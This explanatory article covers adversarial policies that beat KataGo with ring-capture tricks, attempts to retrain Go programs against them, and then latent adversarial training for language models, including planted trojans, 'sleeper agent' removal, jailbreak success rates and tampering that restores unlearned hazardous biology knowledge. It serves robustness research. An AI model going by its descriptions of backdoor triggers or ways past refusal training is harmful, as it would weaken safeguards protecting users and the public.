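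Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the settings for human customs, and that KataGo receives the scoring rules as part of its input. It had trained under many rule sets, and theirs was at least as common as any other. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. This was clearly a mistake under the rules in use. The critics were still right that the mistake reveals little about KataGo's skill at Go, and a small amount of search prevented it. The adversary won about 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits per move, and could not exploit it at 32.

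The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that stops the program from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory it can't lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength in normal play, but it added a weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass, but the patched program had to move. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program consistently and lost to the original.

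### The ring of stones

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, again starting from random weights. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, a tactic that almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly used rings, but it didn't win regularly against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps.

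The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere. Once the adversary captures the ring, KataGo usually cannot make up the loss.

An expert on the team analysed one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its inner group on move 20 and began encircling the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games the adversary won, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the capture.

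The final adversary played the unpatched program at several levels of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's estimated strength | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Weak professional | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Well above the best humans | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Higher still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Far above the best humans | 50 | 72% |

The patched program did slightly better at 4,096 visits, losing 95.7% of its games, so the adversary can't have been relying on the patch. The last two rates are less certain because they come from only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% rate is about 58% to 83%. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

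More search helped KataGo, but only up to a point. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. The adversary also learned to set longer traps. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

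Go players had noticed this limit before. One reply in *a rare katago l&d issue* (2022), a forum thread about an unrelated KataGo mistake, says that search is surprisingly bad at correcting a network whose first judgement is wrong. Human players can revise their judgement during a game as they read ahead.

The search for the ring exploit took 2,223 V100 days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and over 100 times as much as the pass exploit took. Some of that went on refining an adversary that already worked. An earlier version, which had used about 8% of KataGo's training computing, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), published by FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team worked.

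### An attacker that loses to beginners

A stronger Go player could also beat KataGo without exploiting any particular weakness, so the researchers tested the adversary against people. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, the same novice beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points. The researchers also put the ring adversary on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month and finished with a beginner's rank of around 17 kyu.

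The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it loses to beginners. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. Even so, these results show that the adversary is not simply a better Go player than KataGo.

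The adversary transferred poorly to other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which normally beat any human. Even these few wins are remarkable for such a weak player. It won them with the cyclic-group exploit, although its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

The low rates could mean that the other programs evaluate rings better, that they are harder to lure into building one, or that the adversary had never trained against them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, writes in his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the exploit, that the missing training probably mattered more than differences in playing style. He had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misevaluated rings as badly as KataGo did. An adversary trained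 against one of those programs might therefore do much better than 6%, though nobody in the discussion had tried it.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Experts may have failed to predict the exploit because they could not have found it, or because they had not looked in the right way. The public record gives some support to the first explanation. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found either exploit in years of public use, although many players would have loved to beat the program.

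The researchers also tested four simple strategies: playing random moves around the edge of the board, filling the edge in a spiral, playing anywhere at random, and mirroring the opponent's moves. Against the original KataGo without search, the edge strategy won 45% of its games as White. Against the patched program, mirroring won occasionally and the others almost never did. The researchers conclude that the ring exploit is fairly sophisticated.

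This is weak evidence about experts. The researchers modelled the simple strategies on the behaviour of their trained adversary, and no strong player would expect random moves along the edge to beat KataGo. The results suggest that a player is unlikely to find a winning trick by accident, but strong players who deliberately looked for one would have much better ideas.

In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, David Wu writes that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and found that they had "tons of trouble with cyclic groups". People already knew that programs of this type misjudged one such shape, the two-headed dragon, a ring with its two eyes on opposite sides of the loop. Wu thought the new adversary was simply the first program automated to play for these positions.

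Wang and colleagues didn't know about this weakness until after they had trained the adversary, and they say nobody knew a player could exploit it consistently. David Wu did know that the networks misjudged rings, but large rings in real danger probably turn up in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, he says, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The mistake would have looked like a curiosity without a reliable way to make KataGo build a ring, which the adversary found.

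Ordinary players had also reported related blind spots. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), a forum user describes a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chances of winning at up to 90% and overlooked the danger of filling its own liberty, even after the user raised the search to 10,000 playouts. Programs had also long struggled with ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn early, and with one very complicated opening. KataGo's developer had dealt with both by hand, adding a separate ladder calculation and extra training on the opening. As far as these reports show, players found mistakes in particular positions but did not turn them into a general way to win.

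Wang and colleagues say that a position designed by Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired their work. It has several separate columns of black stones and a large white group to their right. Black can always win by connecting the columns, as long as he answers at once whenever White plays between two of them. Dennis guessed correctly that KataGo would fail at this task, which people find trivial. KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black when it played the position out against itself. The position would never arise in a real game, and it has no obvious connection to rings of stones.

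Nobody gave a group of strong players the same goal as the adversary and a few months to reach it. A fair test would show them KataGo's estimates for any position, just as the adversary could consult its policy, and pay them to find a repeatable win rather than to play a good game. Experts didn't anticipate the exploit, but without such a test we can't say that they couldn't have. Given what David Wu had already noticed, it seems quite possible that such a group would have found it.

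### Playing the exploit by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team member who learned the exploit from the adversary's games, is a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

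Pelrine then gave the same bot a handicap of nine stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game, and still won. A professional with that advantage would practically never lose to any human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. FAR AI lists six wins in nine games for him in a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, so Pelrine seems to have applied the attack to Leela Zero more successfully than the program that discovered it. The comparison is rough because his series was short and used less search. However, he had the advantage of understanding what he was trying to build, so he could adapt when Leela Zero replied differently from KataGo, whereas the adversary continued to predict KataGo's moves.

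His wins started an argument about who had beaten the machine. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using a great deal of computation. The guide's author answered that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins. The commenter's distinction is the important one for red-teaming, because a good player with some game records could use the strategy, but finding it took thousands of days of computing.

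Although the exploit was hard to find, it isn't hard to understand, because it uses ideas that every Go player knows, including liberties, surrounding and the race to capture. David Wu's explanation for the mistake, which he considered more than 70% likely to be broadly right, is that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the count keeps going round and includes the same liberties more than once. A person who counted this way would make the same error, but most people would notice that they had returned to where they started.

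This makes the exploit weak evidence that human testers lack the concepts to find such failures. They had the concepts, and at least one of them had seen the mistake, but they had no reason to think that such a rare position could decide game after game. An automated search didn't need a reason, because it kept whatever won games.

It also means that people can use what a compute-intensive search finds without repeating the search. Once they understand the strategy, developers can look for the same weakness in other programs. David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, although FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained adversary beat the updated networks too. Attackers can also try the strategy on programs they can't search directly. Other players have since used rings by hand to beat FineArt, a strong Chinese program that the researchers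 were still trying to get access to when they first discussed their results online.

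## Why retraining did not remove the Go weakness

One extra rule in KataGo's code had stopped the pass exploit. The ring exploit had no such simple fix, so KataGo's developer turned to adversarial training, which trains a system on the inputs that made it fail. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks, along with two defences of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The team, most of whom had worked on the original attack, used the same victim-play method against each defended program, usually starting from an existing adversary to save computing.

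Researchers had some reason for optimism about retraining. KataGo was already far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people understand the ring exploit well enough to teach a novice to avoid it.

### Starting practice games from rings

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions containing rings of stones. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other arrangements. After about a year of this training, the original adversary no longer won.

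New adversaries could still beat KataGo after it was retrained. Against its strongest network of December 2023, a retrained ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits per move. Another adversary won 91% at 512 visits without using a ring. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level, so neither attack depended on weakening the program.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attack lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Its training took 293 V100 days, on top of the 3,378 used to train the adversary it started from. The additional 293 days were about 0.7% of the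 compute used to train KataGo.

### A gift of two stones

The attack without a ring gets KataGo to give away two stones at a moment when it can't afford to. Suppose KataGo is White:

1. Black has a group in White's territory that ought to die. It has one eye, and a lone white stone stands where it needs another.
2. White adds a second stone beside the first, although Black can capture both.
3. Black captures the pair by playing one stone.
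4. White would now like to capture that stone, but doing so would put the whole board back as it was before step 2. The superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position.
5. Black completes the second eye, and the group lives.

*Positional adversarial training*, a web page by the same team, describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and kept repeating the offer. KataGo gave away stones at move 344, which revived one dead group, and again at move 366, which lost the game.

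The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid. Giving up the stones would gain nothing even without the rule. David Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the same shape comes up fairly often in normal games after a different order of moves, where giving up the stones is harmless, and that the network learned to treat the sacrifice as always harmless.

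The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search usually finds it, and the attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit per move but failed at 256 and 512. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift as worth playing and its search stops before reaching the consequences, and a person has trouble arranging the rest of the board to keep both conditions true.

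The gift adversary never beat the original 2022 network, even at four visits. But Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the adversary had probably only learned to steer one particular network into them. An attack that fails to transfer may still exploit a weakness that both networks share.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-written positions can only cover attacks that somebody knows about. Tseng and colleagues automated the process in their second defence, which started with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary and ran for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then retrained the adversary against the improved program.

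The program quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played very poor Go.

The ninth adversary, which the program had not trained against, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. It started from an early network that had not yet discovered rings. During training it discovered them, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the computing that went into the program.

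This last adversary uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. The joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the defender can play on the other. The adversary lets the program build a ring containing several joints, while leaving many of the adversary's own stones open to capture. When the adversary then threatens to split a joint, the program connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the entire ring. The program could have saved the ring by capturing some of the adversary's stones instead.

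### Why each ring was new to the program

All nine rounds produced ring attacks, but the details changed. The second adversary built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth adversaries first claimed an area, then let the program come in and form the ring there. The seventh and eighth used kos, positions where the players could capture single stones back and forth. The ninth settled on a small diamond.

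A Go player sees all these attacks as the same problem. The group inside the ring has few liberties, so the defender has to capture it before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time. They had defined a robust program partly as one that never makes a losing blunder a person would avoid, and none of the defended programs met that standard.

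The program doesn't seem to have learned the general rule. Some invented numbers show how much ground it has to cover without one. A ring may have no eye, a small eye or a large one, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be solid or loosely connected, and it may or may not be racing an outside group for liberties. That makes

3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36

kinds of ring. If the ring, the inner group and the outer group can each have any of ten liberty counts, there are 36 × 10³ = 36,000 cases before we consider size or location.

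Ordinary fights vary as much as large rings do, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn to judge most of them well. Large rings in danger of capture are too rare for that, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't reliably carry over to them. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the program misjudges, so each round of retraining exposes the program to only a small part of the problem.

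### A program without convolutions

KataGo and the other programs that were vulnerable to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested this might be why KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring. A vision transformer instead divides the board into small squares, and its attention mechanism lets each square use information from all the others directly.

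Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

A Go AI built on a transformer had the same weakness. Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also beat a convolutional network trained in the same way, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

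They also built a ring position by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits it evaluated the original position correctly too. This makes it unlikely that the crowded board alone caused the error.

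### Is self-play the cause?

With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither side uses. It can learn a way of evaluating groups that works in every training game but fails badly on groups that form rings.

One of the transformer's games supports this. A professional beat it with the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening on which KataGo had needed extra training. The transformer had no such training and seems to have developed the same gap as early versions of KataGo. Self-play also produced exploitable agents in an earlier experiment in which simulated humanoids fought each other, though those agents were weaker than people to begin with.

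The transformer result shows that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks, but it doesn't establish self-play as the cause, because the new program shared much else with KataGo, including its input features, output layers and tree search. The researchers say the common cause could be deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. There is some evidence that design matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers was considerably harder for the original adversary to beat, although Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable.

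The nine rounds of retraining are also evidence that self-play alone did not cause the weakness. In those rounds the program played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that built rings, and it still failed on slightly different ones. Self-play can explain why rings were missing from the original training, but not why the network generalized so poorly after seeing thousands of them.

A direct test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of training, as well as the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, but they didn't try either.

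### What the defences achieved

The defended programs lost far less often to the attacks they had trained on, and some of the new attacks worked only when the program searched little. The table includes one more attack on the nine-round program, in which the adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring.

| Attack | Program | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
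|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring | KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Retrained ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Large ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Ninth-round ring | Nine-round program | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Bamboo joints | Nine-round program | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
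| Passing, then a ring | Nine-round program | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The percentages include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. The original attack's 10% is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

When KataGo searched for longer, no attack on its defended versions held up as well as the original attack had on the undefended program, and two of them almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, says that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo. That is fair for attacks that still work when KataGo searches a lot, but at low search, the bamboo-joint adversary learned to exploit the nine-round program sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the 2022 network.

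Retraining also made one attack harder for people to carry out. Pelrine failed more than 20 times to copy the retrained ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded when he disguised his last threat as an attempt to capture something else, a trick the automated adversary didn't seem to use. The large ring was easier, and he beat the same network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

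Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become robust if someone could generate a large and varied set of attacks with much less compute. The defence also weakened the program in ordinary play, and the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits.

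### Other games, and KataGo since 2024

Researchers have begun looking for attacks in other settings that are more varied and take fewer resources to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained agent does badly. It collects a range of failures instead of refining one, and it doesn't need gradients or a newly trained opponent.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on chess models that generate moves as text-like sequences. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to get an illegal reply, an error that no competent player would make. One version chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another chooses the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, to lead it into unfamiliar positions.

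An October 2025 release of KataGo added an experimental memory for analysis. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can use that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This could help someone studying a ring, but it is off by default and works only if the user explores the right line. The 2026 release *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* added experimental support for training transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the KataGo project has since released transformer networks that play better and misread complicated fights less often.

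Neither announcement mentions rings, and Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a transformer to fix the weakness. The introduction to Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. The new networks may well be harder to exploit than the May 2024 network, but their higher playing strength doesn't show that they are. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out.

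## Searching a model's internal activations for failures

Retraining deals with attacks that someone has already found, and KataGo kept losing to new ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested making the search for unknown failures easier by no longer requiring it to produce an actual input. Evan Hubinger developed the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example of a failure that no search over inputs could find.

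RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. The model can check a candidate pair by multiplying them, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. Adversarial training would face the same obstacle. But somebody may publish the factors after the model's release, and the failure would then appear in ordinary use.

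### From descriptions of inputs to internal states

In Christiano's relaxed version of adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, an attacker can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. A model must have a realistic chance of behaving acceptably on all of them, and an attacker must be able to easily find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exists. These conditions conflict because an attacker with complete freedom could always offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass that test. In response, Hubinger proposes weighting each description by how likely an input is to fit it. If one input in a million fits a description and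 the model misbehaves on 90% of those inputs, the description adds about 0.9 in a million to the estimated risk.

Latent adversarial training applies a similar relaxation inside the network. A model that reacts to the factors of RSA-2048 must produce some internal signal that they are present before its behaviour changes. An attacker who can edit the activations could set that signal directly, without knowing the factors.

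Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. The part before the split, *f*, turns an input *x* into activations, and the part after it, *g*, turns those activations into an output. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations, and its length can't exceed a budget ε. If *y* is the right answer and *L* is the loss, training looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

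Σᵢ max *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The maximum is the attacker's part, and the program approximates it as follows:

1. Run the model on an input up to the chosen layer.
2. Add a perturbation, run the rest of the model and measure the loss.
3. Compute the gradient and change the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than the budget, shrink it to fit.
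5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then adjust the model's weights so that it gives the right answer despite the perturbation.

Activations can take any value, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps. It doesn't have to find real tokens, which is the difficult part of a suffix search.

### States that no prompt produces

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an ordinary request sets them to (1, 0). The model gives a harmful answer if the activations go far enough in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which we can measure as

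score = 0.6 × first activation + 0.8 × second activation.

The ordinary request scores 0.6, and harmful answers begin at 1.0. With a budget of 0.5, the most effective perturbation points straight along the harmful direction. It is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), which gives

0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.1.

The search has found a failure. But suppose that changing the prompt can move only the first activation, and by no more than 0.5. The highest score that any prompt can reach is then

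0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

No prompt causes this failure. Only someone who can edit the activations would ever see it.

Real networks have the same gap. Casper and colleagues point out that a layer usually can't produce every combination of activations, so some internal states don't correspond to any input. They regard this as useful, because a search over a larger set of states may cover failures that developers would not have found by looking for inputs. Their argument depends on a simple inequality:

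worst score from real inputs within the budget ≤ worst score from any perturbation within the budget.

If harmful answers began at 1.2 instead of 1.0, the search would reach only 1.1 and find nothing. This would guarantee that no prompt within the budget could cause a harmful answer, including prompts nobody is able to write. That guarantee is valuable, even though the same search can give a false alarm when the threshold is 1.0.

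Casper and colleagues reduce the number of impossible states by keeping each perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch of unperturbed inputs. In the example, if the second activation were 0 for every input in the batch, this rule would remove the false alarm. But the rule limits each activation separately, so it still allows combinations of values that never occur.

### Training models to resist internal attacks

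Casper and colleagues tested whether this training protects against failures that developers have no examples of. They planted trojans (hidden responses to a chosen trigger) in several models, then continued training on clean data. They compared perturbing a hidden layer with perturbing the input and with randomly perturbing the hidden layer. For text, they perturbed the input embeddings, and the results did not have to match real tokens.

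The clearest gains were in image classification. The researchers tested the classifier on 18 types of attack not used in training and measured the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack. Their summary measure of this trade-off improved by 68% more with hidden-layer training than with input training. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. Input training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

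The advantage was only about 1% for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, both on attacks written by people and on trojans. In the chatbot Llama-2-7B, hidden-layer training removed a set of eight trojans better than embedding training with one dataset, but worse with another. In some runs, all three kinds of training strengthened the trojans, even though none of the training examples contained a trigger.

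In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a more specific goal, which was to find a perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. Training then teaches the model to refuse anyway. They perturbed the prompt's activations at four layers spread through the network. The table shows the share of attempts against Llama 3 8B that an automatic grader counted as successful.

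| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model in the last column had trained on perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers, so these results don't separate their effects. The true success rates may be lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes the grader counted were false positives. The extra training used nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

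Sheshadri and colleagues also compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model on actual GCG suffixes. On Llama 2, their method did as well or better on all but one measure, and R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many runs through the model. But the researchers could still get past the trained Llama 3 model by hand when they presented a dangerous request as a question about school history. A human tester would probably try a pretext like that early on, so training on strange internal states did not remove the need to test familiar tricks.

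Their trojan experiment comes closest to the RSA-2048 problem. Other researchers had trained five models to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keywords. They scored the answers with a separate model that gives safer text a higher score. For a keyword made of digits and symbols, the average score started at −12.9. Ordinary training to prefer harmless answers raised it to −8.7, and adding internal attacks raised it to 2.7. Internal attacks helped with all five keywords.

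Tests on five planted keywords are not enough to support the researchers' suggestion that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour that survives safety training. The researchers did not know the triggers, but they had harmful text resembling the answers they wanted to prevent. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a small perturbation might not set off the behaviour in a model that registers its trigger less directly.

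More recent work supports the claim that training on internal states protects against attacks made of real text. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify film reviews and attacked them with GCG suffixes. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Trained on suffixes (R2D2) | Trained on embedding perturbations | Trained on hidden-layer perturbations |
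|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% |

Hidden-layer training gave the best protection for all three models. On Llama 3.1, each step used less than a twentieth of the computing that R2D2 did, although R2D2 might have improved with more rounds. The comparison with embedding perturbations is less clear, because that method changed under 1% of the model's weights while hidden-layer training changed all of them. These models were also only sorting reviews, so the results are weak evidence of whether a chatbot would refuse harmful requests.

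### Soft prompts and tampering

The embeddings are the earliest point in the network where someone can run such a search. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that an attacker optimizes and feeds to the model in place of real tokens. In the earlier film-review example, the search had to choose among the embeddings of words, such as (1.2, −0.5) for "gravel". A soft prompt could use (1.5, −0.4), which belongs to no word.

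Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can edit its hidden layers, retrain its weights, or feed it a soft prompt, which can't be typed into a chat window. An internal state that no typed prompt produces can therefore still be dangerous in an open model. But *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their release don't mention tampering.

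Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how well models would resist new prompts. They compare this to designing a building for loads several times heavier than it will carry. They made 65 versions of Llama 3 8B using eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks, including GCG and a prompt written by a person, and six kinds of tampering. The tampering included soft prompts, hidden-layer perturbations, deleting some of the weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of text.

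The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and for four of the eight methods. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
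| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Tampering brought most of it back, and the researchers report that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods. TAR resisted better, but the model could barely write fluent text afterwards.

None of the unlearning methods had trained against the five prompt attacks, so Che and colleagues used these attacks as stand-ins for ones that nobody has invented yet. Models that were more vulnerable to soft prompts, hidden-layer perturbations or fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning generally recovered more knowledge than any prompt did, which is why the researchers consider it a cautious estimate of what a new prompt might achieve. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards and says that fine-tuning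 overestimates a model's robustness.)

This caution is only an empirical pattern. A fine-tuned model has different weights, so it won't necessarily fail everywhere that a prompt could make the original fail. The table includes an exception, where the best prompt attack on the original model did better than the best tampering attack. Two of the fine-tuning attacks also trained on biology papers, so they may have retaught the model some of the material. The correlation is still useful to a developer who has to compare several defences and can't wait for attackers to invent new prompts.

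Studies have tested defences against tampering in different ways. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have proposed dozens of these defences in the past several years. *TamperBench* provides a shared set of attacks and measures both how harmful a model becomes and how capable it remains. Measuring capability matters because, as with TAR, a defence can look strong when the model simply no longer works well. *TamperBench* also reports that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones, so attackers may soon be able to tamper with models as capable as today's closed systems.

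### Using the results, and when the bound fails

Whether false alarms matter depends on what a developer does with them. Training a model to resist an internal state that no prompt can produce uses some computing and may slightly reduce the model's capability. Llama 3 lost 2.5 points on MMLU in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, and the Llama model that He and colleagues trained lost three points of accuracy on ordinary reviews. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protection against triggers that nobody can write down. A false alarm is more of a problem when deciding whether to release a closed model. A harmful internal state is only weak evidence that some prompt would produce it, and the perturbation is a list of numbers that doesn't identify which prompts to try.

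A search that finds no failure can mislead as well. Suppose a tester in the two-activation example sets the budget at 0.3. The highest score the search can reach is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the model appears safe. If some unusual prompt moves the first activation by 0.7, the real score is

0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02,

and the model gives a harmful answer. The inequality is still true, but it covers only inputs within the budget. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

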